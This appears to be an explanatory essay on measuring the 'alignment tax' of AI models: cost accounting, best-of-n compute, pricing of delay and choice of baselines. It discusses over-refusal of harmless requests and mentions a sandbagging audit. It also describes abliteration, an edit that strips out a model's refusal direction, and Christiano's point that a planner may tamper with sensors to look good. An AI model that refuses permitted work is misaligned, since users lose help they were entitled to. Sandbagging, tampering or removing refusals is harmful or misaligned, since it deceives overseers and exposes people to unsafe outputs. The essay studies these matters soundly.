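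This settles the question for research aimed only at future systems, but it helps less with research that today's models rely on. InstructGPT depended on years of earlier work on learning from human preferences, and OpenAI's later models reused the software and data made for InstructGPT. Leike includes the RLHF software in InstructGPT's development cost, which makes the first model look expensive and its successors cheap.

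Suppose a company spends 12 million dollars developing an alignment method and then 1 million applying it to each of four models. It could charge all the research to the first model, for a tax of 13 million on that model and 1 million on each of the others. It could also spread the research evenly, for a tax of 4 million each. Or it could leave the research out and report 1 million per model. The company spends 16 million in every case, but under the last method the taxes add up to only 4 million.

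Which of these to use depends on the question. A company deciding whether to align its fourth model can't recover what it spent on the research, so only the last million should affect its decision. A company deciding whether to start an alignment programme at all should consider the full 16 million. If the company publishes the method, its competitors can align their own models for a million each without paying for the research. The 12 million then puts the company that did the research at a disadvantage, even though it doesn't make any later model more expensive to align.

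Unfinished research is harder to exclude from the alignment tax. If a developer has a powerful model but no adequate way to align it, the developer can't release it safely until general alignment research provides one. Universities or other companies may pay for that research, but the delay is part of the alignment tax on that particular model.

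## Can the different costs be measured in one unit?

A developer who has to choose between releasing a slightly weaker model now and a better one in three months needs to compare lost performance with lost time. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* measures lost performance as the percentage of extra compute an aligned model needs when answering to match an unaligned one. Compute has a price, so this converts lost performance into money. Staff and data also cost money, and the developer can put a price on time too, though with more guesswork.

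### From lost performance to extra compute

Leike's examples use best-of-n, which means drawing *n* answers from a model and keeping the best. If the aligned model needs best-of-2 on every task to match the unaligned one, it uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100 percent.

In his second example the model needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, and he puts the tax at 4 × 10 = 40 percent. That holds if the four answers come on top of a first attempt, for example because users see one answer, reject it and ask for four more. If the first attempt counts among the four, only three answers are extra and the tax is 30 percent. His best-of-2 example counts this second way. For *n* answers on a fraction *f* of tasks, the formula is then

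*tax = f × (n − 1)*

This leaves out the compute needed to choose between the answers. If scoring an answer takes a tenth as much compute as writing one, best-of-2 on every task uses 2.2 times as much compute as a single unscored answer, a tax of 120 percent.

The extra compute can go into longer reasoning instead of repeated answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes running a smaller model at higher reasoning effort to match a larger one, because the smaller model is then easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the additional compute a "monitorability tax".

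One can also convert lost benchmark points into compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, rely on earlier findings that scores rise with the logarithm of the compute used in answering, as long as the model isn't close to full marks. Each doubling of compute then adds roughly the same number of points, *k*, and making up a loss of *d* points costs

*tax = 2^(d/k) − 1*

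If doubling the compute adds 4 points to a test score, a 4-point loss is a tax of 100 percent, an 8-point loss 300 percent and a 12-point loss 700 percent. On a test where doubling adds 20 points, the same 4-point loss is a tax of about 15 percent. So the test with the biggest drop in score may not have the biggest tax in compute.

Running costs that don't restore any performance fit the unit easily. OpenAI's safety monitoring adds 20 percent overhead, so its tax is 20 percent. The roughly fivefold slowdown from *ALIGNBEAM* would be a tax of about 400 percent if compute rose in step with time. But the two may not rise together, since drawing four answers in parallel uses four times the compute and takes about as long as drawing one.

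### When extra compute can't make up the loss

Suppose an unaligned model solves 80 percent of a set of problems and an aligned one solves 60 percent. If the aligned model has a 60 percent chance of solving each problem on each attempt, and something can recognise a correct answer, best-of-2 raises its score to 1 − 0.4², or 84 percent, so the tax is a little under 100 percent. If it instead always solves the same 60 problems out of 100 and never the other 40, its benchmark score is the same, but a million attempts would still give 60 percent, and no value of T is large enough.

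A different group from the one that wrote *Safety Tax*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how far an operator can get by drawing answers and selecting among them. Their result depends on two quantities. One is a coverage coefficient, *C*, which is large when the model seldom produces the answers one wants. If the ideal answer is a single text that the model writes one time in a hundred, *C* is 100. The other is *ε*, the typical error of the reward model that scores the answers. They proved that for any selection method there are cases where the result falls short of the ideal by at least

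*¼ × √(C × ε²)*

With *C* at 100 and a typical error of 0.1 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is 0.25. This is a worst case, so a particular task may go better. But the formula doesn't include the number of answers, so in such a case the operator can't get below this shortfall by buying more compute. Halving the scorer's error would halve the shortfall.

Best-of-n can also get worse as *n* grows. The more answers the model writes, the more likely one of them is a bad answer that the reward model overrates. In the team's tests on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with the number of answers and then fell. The team designed another selection method that avoids this fall, though the same limit applies to it.

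Choosing the best answer is easiest when a program can check the work, as with code that has a set of tests. For an essay or a piece of advice there may be no reliable scorer, and then the loss can't be measured in compute, even if the model often writes excellent answers. The scorer may also have the same flaw as the model. If InstructGPT's reward model did favour hedging, it would probably have picked one of the most evasive of ten answers about the cannonball and the pumpkin.

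Refusals cause a different problem. If a model refuses a harmless security question nine times out of ten, ten attempts will produce at least one answer about 65 percent of the time. But an operator who kept trying until the model complied would also get answers to harmful questions that it usually refuses, and would lose some of the safety that was supposed to justify the tax.

It makes more sense to price a refusal by what the customer spends dealing with it. Suppose a firm sends 1,000 requests at one cent each, the model wrongly refuses 20, and an employee paid 30 dollars an hour spends two minutes on each refusal. The refusals add 20 dollars of labor to a 10-dollar bill, a tax of 200 percent, although the model failed on only 2 percent of the requests.

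The measure can also fail when alignment helps. Leike doubts that even a lot of extra compute would have made most customers prefer a similarly sized base model over InstructGPT, so InstructGPT's negative tax can't be expressed as a percentage.

### Development costs per request

A development cost arises once, so the amount it adds to each request depends on how many requests the model gets. Suppose a model costs one cent per request to run, and alignment work adds 20 million dollars to its development cost. If customers send 10 billion requests before the company retires the model, the alignment work adds 0.2 cents per request, or 20 percent of the running cost. If they send only 1 billion, it adds 2 cents per request, or 200 percent.

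The percentage also depends on which cost one divides by. With 10 billion requests, the 20 million dollars is 10 percent of the other development costs, 20 percent of the running costs and about 7 percent of the two together. Leike's guess of 5 to 20 percent for InstructGPT is a share of GPT-3's development cost, so one can't add it to a percentage of inference compute without knowing how much people used the model.

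Once both costs are in cents per request, a developer can compare dissimilar methods. Perhaps it could skip the 20 million dollars of training and get the same safety from a filter that adds 10 percent to the cost of running the model, or 0.1 cents per request. The filter is cheaper if the model handles fewer than 20 billion requests, and the training is cheaper if it handles more. The filter also has the advantage that the developer pays for it only as requests arrive, whereas it has to pay for training before it knows whether anybody wants the model.

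### Putting a price on delay

Delay is harder to convert because the developer doesn't pay for it directly. One approach is to estimate how much cheaper rival products become in the meantime. At the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the cost of a given score falls about 13-fold a year. A company whose product is *m* months late would then charge

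*13^(m/12)*

times as much as its rivals for the same performance.

For three months this is 13 to the power 0.25, or about 1.9. If the company had planned to sell its product in January for a dollar per task and alignment work delays it until April, rivals will by then charge about 53 cents, so the delay is equivalent to a tax of 90 percent. A one-month delay is equivalent to a tax of 24 percent, and a six-month delay to a tax of about 260 percent.

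This calculation assumes that the company would have matched the cheapest product in January and that its own costs don't fall while it waits. The second assumption overstates the disadvantage somewhat, because part of the fall in prices comes from cheaper hardware, which the late company can also buy, and part from competition, which pushes companies to accept lower profits. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects and estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs about threefold a year. At that rate, after three months the company's costs would be 1.3 times its rivals'. The gap would be smaller if the company could adopt its rivals' improvements.

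The result also depends heavily on which price one follows:

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Fall in a year | Disadvantage after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | Reaching a given benchmark score | 13 times | 1.9 times |
| Roodman and Bye, scores only just reached | The same | 75 times | 2.9 times |
| Roodman and Bye, two years later | The same | 4.7 times | 1.5 times |
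| Gundlach and colleagues | Reaching a given benchmark score, for models from 2024 and 2025 | 5 to 10 times | 1.5 to 1.8 times |

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, before competition and better technology bring the price down. So a company at the frontier loses more by being late than one selling an older ability. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for market prices and that readers shouldn't treat the figures as exact. Gundlach and colleagues had such limited data on software engineering that they couldn't rule out that prices there had not fallen at all.

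*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a much lower estimate. Using about 21,000 list prices and a scale of model capability, Zhu found that the price per token at constant quality fell only about 1.7-fold a year between January 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, a three-month delay would leave a company about 1.14 times as expensive as its rivals. The quality-adjusted price didn't fall at all between January and July 2026, and Zhu's more limited data on the price of a completed task don't establish a decline.

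These estimates differ partly because Zhu's index covers list prices across the market, while the other two studies mostly follow the cheapest models at each level. The higher figures are more relevant if customers will switch to whichever rival is cheapest, but Zhu's is probably closer if they mostly compare typical offers or stay with a supplier they know.

Suppose a product's running cost is 10 percent above its rivals' and development work adds another 20 percent, so that each request costs 1.3 times what it otherwise would. If the product is also three months late, that figure is multiplied by a factor for the fall in prices during the delay. Epoch AI's average gives a total of 1.3 × 1.9, or about 2.5 times the rivals' price, while Zhu's estimate gives about 1.5 times. The choice between these two estimates of how fast prices fall changes the total more than all the company's spending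 on alignment does.

Neither total includes the sales the company missed before April. Leike calls this a commercial opportunity cost and notes that it exists even without competitors, if customers would have paid to use the unaligned model. If a product would have earned 10 million dollars a month in profit, a three-month delay loses 30 million. One can treat that loss like a development cost and spread it over the later requests.

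### Averaging over tasks

An expensive safety measure may add little to the total if the operator seldom uses it. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, imagines keeping very costly and very safe agents for the small share of actions that could lead to catastrophe. If 0.1 percent of actions cost a hundred times as much as before and the rest cost the same, the average cost is

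*0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099*

which is a tax of 9.9 percent. Gooen rounds it to 10.

The sum is correct only if the critical actions were no more expensive than the others to begin with. Gooen's examples of critical work, which include developing frontier language models and migrating a major company's database, are probably long jobs. If such actions already cost ten times the average, they account for 1 percent of spending, and making them a hundred times as expensive adds 99 percent to the total. The weights should therefore be shares of spending rather than shares of actions.

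Someone also has to find the critical actions. If checking each action added 2 percent to its price, checking all of them would add 2 percent overall, and the checks might miss some critical actions. Gooen also suggests confining the dangerous part of the work to a few places, as companies do when they give only a few trusted employees access to the bank account. He accepts that none of this would work if risk were spread widely across tasks, though he doesn't expect that.

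Leike makes a similar calculation for using AI to do alignment research. If the research without the tax would cost 1 percent as much as developing a new AI system, a 1,000 percent tax on the research would raise its cost to only 11 percent of the development cost.

An average can mislead a particular customer. In Gooen's example, the average is 9.9 percent, but a firm that did only critical database migrations would pay a hundred times as much as before.

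### A tax that varies with capability and safety

Even a perfect conversion into dollars would give the tax only for one system at one level of safety. In *Safety tax functions* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that it is more useful to treat the tax as a function of a dangerous technology's capability. He asks how much safety the technology needs at each level of capability. He measures both capability and safety by the total investment behind them, in dollars or researcher-months, and the tax is the ratio of safety investment to capability investment.

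Some problems are "once-and-done". Once engineers learn to build with fire-resistant materials, they can use them in much larger buildings too, so the safety investment levels off while the technology keeps growing. Other problems are ongoing, as in computer security, where each advance gives attackers new openings. Most are a mixture, like noisy signals, a problem that error-correcting codes solved but at a small loss of efficiency every time someone uses them.

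Cotton-Barratt expects the required tax typically to rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level. A weak technology needs little safety work. A mature one needs only routine precautions, because there is nothing important left to discover. In between, developers have to pay for the research as well. With invented numbers, the curve might look like this:

| Total spent on capability | Total safety spending needed | Required tax |
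|---|---|---|
| 10 million dollars | 0.1 million | 1% |
| 100 million dollars | 50 million | 50% |
| 1 billion dollars | 300 million | 30% |
| 10 billion dollars | 500 million | 5% |

The last row's figure of 5 percent for the cost of safety is correct, but it would have been dangerous as a guide. A developer who had kept safety spending at 5 percent throughout would have spent only 5 million dollars by the second row, a tenth of what was needed. Cotton-Barratt therefore considers how high the peak is, how suddenly it arrives and how long it lasts, as well as the long-run level.

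The table also assumes a fixed idea of "safe enough". At a given level of capability, limiting the risk of disaster to 1 percent might require a tax of 50 percent, while limiting it to 0.1 percent might require 200 percent. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk, like contour lines on a map. Where people understand a problem well, extra safety mostly comes from adding backups, and the curves lie close together. For AI they may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

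His common unit has problems, some of which he points out. Total investment mixes research with the cost of applying it, so the curve depends on how widely people use the technology. He thinks the two are linked closely enough in practice that this needn't matter much. That seems optimistic for software, where one company may serve ten times as many requests as another with the same research behind it. Timing is another problem, because some safety work may be impossible to start until systems reach a certain capability, and an extra hundred researcher-months before then wouldn't help.

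In a second post, *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt guesses where the safety tax peaks as AI grows more capable, counting only the safety needed to avoid an existential catastrophe. He expects a low tax for the first systems about as capable as people, because such systems would find it hard to build an independent base of power or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret. He puts the peak at mild to moderate superintelligence. He thinks researchers will have worked out much of the theory and practice of supervising AI by the time it is far beyond that level.

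AI can also raise the necessary tax by speeding up capability research more than safety research, or lower it by doing the reverse. Cotton-Barratt suspects that capability research will be easier to automate at first, because good measures of progress are easier to design for it. The necessary tax could therefore be very different in two worlds with equally capable systems, depending on which kind of research AI learned to do first.

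Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident in this picture, and he offers arguments for it rather than data. In the comments, Will Aldred questioned whether strong superintelligence would be philosophically competent, putting the chance at 30 or 40 percent if developers made no special effort. Cotton-Barratt replied that he was relying only on a weaker skill, the ability to reason well about factual questions whose answers nobody can test yet. Developers could train for it on small problems where they already know the answer. If that training didn't carry over to judging whether a more powerful AI is safe, the tax might stay high well past the point where he expects it to fall.

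## Which model should stand in for the unaligned one in a measurement?

A study of the alignment tax usually subtracts one model's score from another's. The result can change from a loss to a gain depending on which model the researchers choose as the baseline. In this invented example, a company gives the same 100 questions to its released model and to three possible baselines:

| Model | Correct answers | Apparent effect of alignment on the released model |
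|---|---|---|
| Base model with a plain prompt | 55 | Gain of 22 |
| Base model with worked examples in the prompt | 68 | Gain of 9 |
| Helpful-only model | 80 | Loss of 3 |
| Released model | 77 | |

Worked examples raise the base model's score by 13 points, because they show it what sort of answer to give. Training it to follow instructions adds another 12, and training it to refuse harmful requests takes away 3, for a total gain of 22. Instruction training makes a model more aligned by Christiano's definition, but a company with no interest in safety would pay for it too, since most customers want a model that answers their questions. Neither comparison with the base model isolates the 3-point loss from refusal training.

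Researchers have at least eight baselines to choose from:

| Baseline | What stays the same | What else differs | Can outsiders get it? | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | Pretraining and size | All post-training, including training in useful skills | Often for open models, rarely for closed ones | What did post-training change overall? |
| Base model, worked examples | Pretraining and size | All post-training, and the prompt | As above | How much did post-training add to what a good prompt can do? |
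| SFT model before RLHF | Pretraining and SFT | Everything RLHF taught, helpful or cautious | Sometimes, and they can make one from an open base model | What did RLHF change? |
| Helpful-only model | Pretraining and most post-training | Possibly other details of training | Hardly ever | What does training a model to refuse cost? |
| Same recipe without the safety data | The rest of the recipe | Whatever replaces the safety data | Only if they can train it | What does this safety data cost? |
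| Previous release | The developer | Data, design, ability and safeguards | Usually, while it is still on sale | Is the new product better than the old one? |
| Rival's product | The task and the date | Nearly everything, including the rival's own alignment work | Yes, if they pay | Would a customer switch? |
| Same budget, all spent on capability | Total spending | How the developer spends it | No, somebody would have to build it | What did the developer give up? |

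### Base models

A base model with a plain prompt often does badly because it continues the text instead of answering. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote more story assignments. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options. GPT-3 did answer the code question roughly half the time, so a test that took only one response could easily have underestimated the model.

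Worked examples remove some of this confusion, but their effect depends on who writes them. For the comparison with InstructGPT, two researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before customers' requests, and the team used the version its reward model scored highest. That prompt cut InstructGPT's win rate from 85 percent to 71, and a longer search might have cut it further.

Raters also preferred the InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the prompted GPT-3 with 175 billion. If the alignment tax is read as a cost, it is strongly negative here, because a much cheaper model did better at what customers asked for. The requests may have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier versions of it. The team therefore also compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 without the extra prompt on requests that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results didn't change significantly.

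However, InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions as well. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first in training and left refusals for later work, so InstructGPT was close to what developers now call a helpful-only model. Its success against GPT-3 shows how much customers gain from a model that follows instructions, but it shows almost nothing about what they lose when a model refuses some of them.

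The word "base" can also mislead. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, the "base" models are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, assistants that had already been through post-training, so the tax it reports is the performance lost by aligning an aligned model further. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* starts with the score of a model trained only to predict text and subtracts a later score, allowing several stages of training between the two. If the company in the invented example did all its post-training for safety, that formula would give a tax of 55 − 77, or −22 points.

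Even a true base model may have had some alignment training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes experiments that added safety measures at different points in pretraining. Models that got them earlier complied with more harmless requests. A researcher who used one of these base models as the unaligned baseline would miss this benefit and any loss of ability those measures caused.

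### The model before RLHF

Using the SFT model as the baseline avoids most of the trouble with prompts, because the model already answers questions. But the comparison then measures only the effects of training after SFT. Kim and Seo, for example, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on 161,000 answers that people had preferred, and then used reinforcement learning. Comparing the final model with the fine-tuned one wouldn't show whether the fine-tuning had made the model worse at something.

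An SFT model isn't necessarily less safe than its successor either. Ouyang and colleagues used their largest SFT model as the reference in preference tests because it performed near the middle of the range. In a separate test of toxic language, it was the least toxic of their models, but raters liked its text least. They suspected that its answers were very short or degenerate. If so, a researcher who treated it as the unaligned model would find the opposite of an alignment tax, with RLHF making the system more useful and slightly less safe.

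### Helpful-only models and lifted safeguards

The helpful-only model is the best match for measuring how much refusal training lowers performance, but developers seldom let outsiders use one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists helpful-only variants among the details that developers report about their dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes an audit of a helpful-only version, in a section on whether the model might deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous abilities. To measure the alignment tax with a helpful-only model, a developer would also have to test it on the ordinary tasks that customers care about.

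Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, so it is not a helpful-only version of it. Any ability the model lost in alignment training is missing from both, and comparing them measures only the performance lost to Fable's extra safeguards. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 on subjects that didn't trigger its filters. On subjects that did, it scored about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answered in its place. The tax from the filters was close to zero for most work, and on blocked subjects it was the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Outsiders couldn't check this properly because Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners.

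### Making an unaligned model

If no suitable baseline is available, researchers can try to make one from a released model. *Who Pays More for Safety*, published in August 2026, did this for the assistants Gemma-3-27B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. It rejected base models because they often can't hold a coherent conversation. It also rejected helpful-only models, because developers withhold them and a model built for adversarial testing may still contain some safety training.

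Instead, it used a technique called abliteration. When a model reads harmful and harmless prompts, its internal activity differs in a fairly consistent way, and one can describe this difference as a direction, *r*. The technique removes that direction from some of the model's weights:

*W′ = W − r rᵀ W*

Here *W* is a table of weights, *W′* is the edited table, and *r* has length one. The edited model can no longer write much information along this direction, so it refuses far less often. The method avoids further training, which could have introduced other differences.

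The researchers then gave both versions of each model harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. They took 100 prompts from each of three collections and translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They used another model, GPT-5-mini, to judge which answer was more helpful, and ran each comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time.

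The paper defines Safety Cost as the probability that the judge prefers the unaligned model's answer, but the score also accounts for ties and the size of each preference. The two models' scores add up to 100 percent, so identical models would get 50 percent each. A Safety Cost below 50 percent means the judge found the aligned model more helpful.

These are the averages across the three collections. The second column shows how often each model gave unsafe answers to a separate set of harmful prompts in English, before and after the editing:

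| Model | Unsafe answers, before and after | Safety Cost in English | Average for the other five languages | Difference from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% and 84% | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7% and 66% | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8% and 30% | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 7% and 79% | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 points |

Most of these costs are below 50 percent. Taken at face value, the figures for Gemma mean that alignment made it more helpful in English and, on average, in the other languages too, though by less, so the "higher cost" for speakers of those languages would be a smaller benefit.

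The editing may have caused part of this apparent benefit by damaging the baseline. On general multilingual tests, Gemma's average fell from 66.0 to 62.2 after editing, and Qwen3's fell from 69.2 to 65.5. Llama lost less than half a point, but its edited version gave unsafe answers to only 30 percent of harmful prompts. Llama's Safety Cost may therefore be close to 50 partly because the two versions weren't very different.

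The paper uses English as a second baseline because pretraining text and alignment work centre heavily on English. Subtracting the English figure also cancels out any damage that affects all languages equally. The damage was similar across languages. On general tests, the average difference from the English loss was 0.6 points for Llama and 1.9 for Qwen2.5, and the other two models fell in between. The differences between languages are therefore more reliable than the losses themselves.

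The differences also depend on the kind of question. With ordinary instructions that weren't likely to trigger caution, Gemma's difference fell from 19.3 points to 6.2, and Qwen2.5's disappeared. Limiting the original comparison to answers of similar length reduced the difference to 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. So these two models do seem to serve speakers of the other languages worse when a harmless question sounds dangerous. The paper's more general claim, that non-English users consistently lose more, doesn't fit Qwen3, and the average difference for Llama is tiny. The paper attributes Qwen3's result to safety training that has less effect outside English. But on harmful prompts, the released Qwen3 was about as safe in the other languages, with 3 to 10 percent unsafe answers compared with 7 percent in English.

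### Leaving out the safety data

The same researchers also made a baseline without editing any weights. They trained two assistants from Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One also got 20,000 English safety examples, chosen using Olmo 3's published recipe. The other, the baseline, got 20,000 more ordinary instructions in several languages. The researchers could be sure that the baseline had seen no safety data after pretraining, which nobody outside the company that trained a released model can establish for that model.

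In English, the Safety Cost was 57.9 percent, so the safety data made the model somewhat less helpful on this kind of prompt. In Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, it averaged 41.6 percent. The researchers left out Korean because the small models wrote it badly. They took the higher English figure as agreement with the editing method, which had also given Qwen3 a higher cost in English than in the other languages.

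The two methods agree on that, but the 41.6 percent figure is hard to explain. If the safety training had no effect outside English, the two assistants should have been about equally helpful, and the figure should have been near 50. Instead, the judge preferred the assistant trained on fewer instructions in those languages. Some other difference between the two sets of 20,000 examples, such as the quality of the answers, may be responsible.

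The experiment also shows that "without the safety data" can mean two things. A researcher can remove the 20,000 safety examples and train on the remaining 60,000, which shows the effect of adding the safety data to an otherwise unchanged recipe. Or, as here, the researcher can replace them with other instructions, which shows what the developer could have done with the same amount of training. If the extra instructions are useful, the second comparison gives a larger tax.

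In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in whether they learned when to refuse or learned to keep their answers safe. Both had the same amount of safety training, so comparing them can show which method has the lower alignment tax, but not how large either tax is. The researchers also compared two OpenAI products trained with these methods, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, and saw broadly similar patterns. They considered this comparison more realistic but less controlled, because the products also differed in design, training data and overall ability.

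### Earlier models and rivals

The previous release is often the easiest baseline for a developer to use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) mainly compares the model with GPT-5.2 Thinking, since there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. This comparison suits customers deciding whether to upgrade, but it can hide an alignment tax when other improvements offset it. GPT-5.4 Thinking had such improvements, and it was also OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for high cybersecurity ability. In the invented example, if the previous release had scored 70, the company could report a gain of 7 points even though refusal training had lowered the score by 3.

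*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) uses two generations of Qwen models to argue that better training data eliminated the alignment tax. Its evidence is a measure of the models' internals called coupling, which was 0.025 for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.830 for a Qwen3 model of about the same size. But the paper concedes that it can't fully separate the effect of the data from that of other changes in the training recipe, so the comparison suggests only that something in the newer recipe helped.

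A rival's product is the right baseline for judging whether customers have a reason to switch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks where its filters didn't intervene, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8 percent. When the evaluators included tasks that the filters had diverted to Opus 4.8, the figures were 22.0 and 24.0 percent. The filters may have widened the gap by about one percentage point, although the set of tasks also changed. The gap isn't Fable's alignment tax, because GPT-5.5 has safeguards too. If alignment had lowered each model's score by five points, comparing the two wouldn't reveal the loss.

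### The same budget, spent on capability

Of the eight baselines, the equal-budget one is closest to what a developer gives up, and InstructGPT shows roughly how one might estimate it. SFT and RLHF took 1.8 percent as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, so a rival that put all its compute into pretraining could have trained GPT-3 for 1.8 percent longer. Even if alignment cost 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, the top of the range that Leike guessed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the rival could have afforded only a slightly better GPT-3. Since raters preferred InstructGPT to a model 135 times its size, they would almost certainly have preferred it to the rival's model too.

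But a sensible rival would have noticed that customers wanted a model that followed instructions, and would have spent the money on much the same training as OpenAI did. The tax would then have been close to zero. To define this baseline, one has to specify what the rival would have bought as well as the size of its budget.

### Prompts, samples and refusals

Even with the same two models, the test conditions can change the sign of the tax. InstructGPT's results on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, depend heavily on whether the prompt contains worked examples. The tax was 2 points when both models were given examples and about 12 when neither was. If only GPT-3 had been given examples, the tax would have been 20 points, and if only InstructGPT had been given them, it would have scored 6 points higher than GPT-3. Using the same prompt for both models isn't always fair, since a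 base model may need examples that an assistant can do without. A study can report each model's score with the same prompt and also with the best prompt found for that model, provided that it puts similar effort into finding each one.

The comparison also depends on how many attempts each model gets per problem. Suppose an aligned model always solves the same 60 problems out of 100, while an unaligned one has a 40 percent chance of solving each problem on each attempt. With one attempt, the aligned model is ahead by 20 points. With five attempts and a program that recognises correct answers, the unaligned model solves 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent, and the aligned model is behind by 32 points. Temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, also affects how much a model gains from extra attempts. For their coding test, Askell and colleagues reported a temperature of 0.6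 and a second setting that excluded the least likely tokens.

Refusals can make an even bigger difference. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's filters had blocked. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56 percent and moved Fable from second place to 94th. The same change lowered its score on Vals AI's overall index only slightly, from 75.14 to 74.92 percent.

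Both GPQA scores reflect results that customers could get. Anthropic's own apps automatically passed blocked questions to Opus, while a programmer using the model directly got a refusal unless the fallback was on. Neither score measures what Fable could have done without the filters. Leaving out the blocked questions would come closer, but it would also remove most of the subjects the filters were designed for. The scores apply to the product as it was in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a later update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false alarms.

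A refusal can also be partial. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* sorts answers to harmless requests into four groups: helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. It counts only the last two as excessive refusal, so a model that complied with vague, useless answers would score well. The judge in *Who Pays More for Safety* compared the content of the answers, so it could detect that kind of loss. It found many cases where both models complied but the aligned one gave less usable information.

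The judge was instructed to prefer answers over refusals, which is reasonable only if the prompts really are harmless. One prompt asked for historical examples of homemade explosives and how people made them. Llama refused, the edited version gave a list, and the judge strongly preferred the list. The collection classes this prompt as harmless, so the refusal counts as part of the alignment tax, but someone who thought the question was dangerous would count it as the safety the developer wanted.

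### What a study has to report

For readers to interpret an alignment tax, a study needs to state:

- which model is the baseline, what training it had, and how the researchers obtained it, since "base" or "unaligned" isn't enough;
- every known difference between the two models, including what replaced any safety data;
- how safe each model is on the same test, so that readers can see what the tax paid for;
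- which tasks the models did, what prompts they got, and whether those included worked examples;
- how many answers each model could give, at what temperature and length, and how the researchers chose among them;
- how the score treats refusals, partial refusals and answers from a substitute model, and who decided which requests were harmless;
- what value means "no tax", and whether a positive number is a loss or a gain.

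If the product can change after release, the study also needs to give the version and the date.

For the invented company, a usable report might read: "We asked each model 100 harmless questions once, with the same plain prompt, and counted refusals as wrong. The released model answered 77 correctly, and a version trained the same way but without refusal training answered 80. On a separate set of harmful requests, the released model complied with 2 percent and the other version with 85 percent." A reader could still think the company should have compared its model with a rival's, but would know what the 3-point difference measured and how much the refusal training reduced compliance with harmful requests.

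## Why is the unaligned alternative so hard to specify?

Researchers take their baselines from models that exist or that they can make. The unaligned counterfactual is the system people would have had if nobody had spent anything on alignment. It doesn't exist, so somebody has to describe it. Paul Christiano tried to in March 2018 with "An unaligned benchmark", which described one AI algorithm that he thought could be both powerful and dangerous. He aimed to find a safe variant that was nearly as good. He argued that the further aligned AI falls short of such a benchmark, the more pressure everyone will feel to give up on it and "take their chances".

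### Christiano's benchmark

The algorithm trains three things side by side:

- A generative model learns to predict sequences of the AI's actions and observations, so it can forecast what the AI would see if it acted in a certain way.
- A reward function learns to score those sequences. People look at actions and predicted observations and give them marks, and the reward function learns to predict the marks.
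- A policy, which proposes actions, learns together with a value function, which estimates how well things will turn out. The method is roughly that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. A search looks ahead through many possible actions, and the policy learns to propose whatever the search found best.

Christiano thought this system could plausibly outcompete humans decisively if its networks were very powerful. He also thought it was unsafe, because it searches for plans that look good to people, and controlling what the sensors show may be easier than improving the world. The networks could also learn goals that happened to earn good marks in training but nobody wanted.

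He hoped his own research could produce a system nearly as good as the benchmark without these dangers, and he named three problems that researchers would have to solve first. Amplification, in which AI systems help a person make judgements that the person couldn't make alone, has to work well enough without adding significant overhead. Researchers also need reliability techniques that eliminate all bad behaviour, and a definition of "bad" that works for both amplification and reliability.

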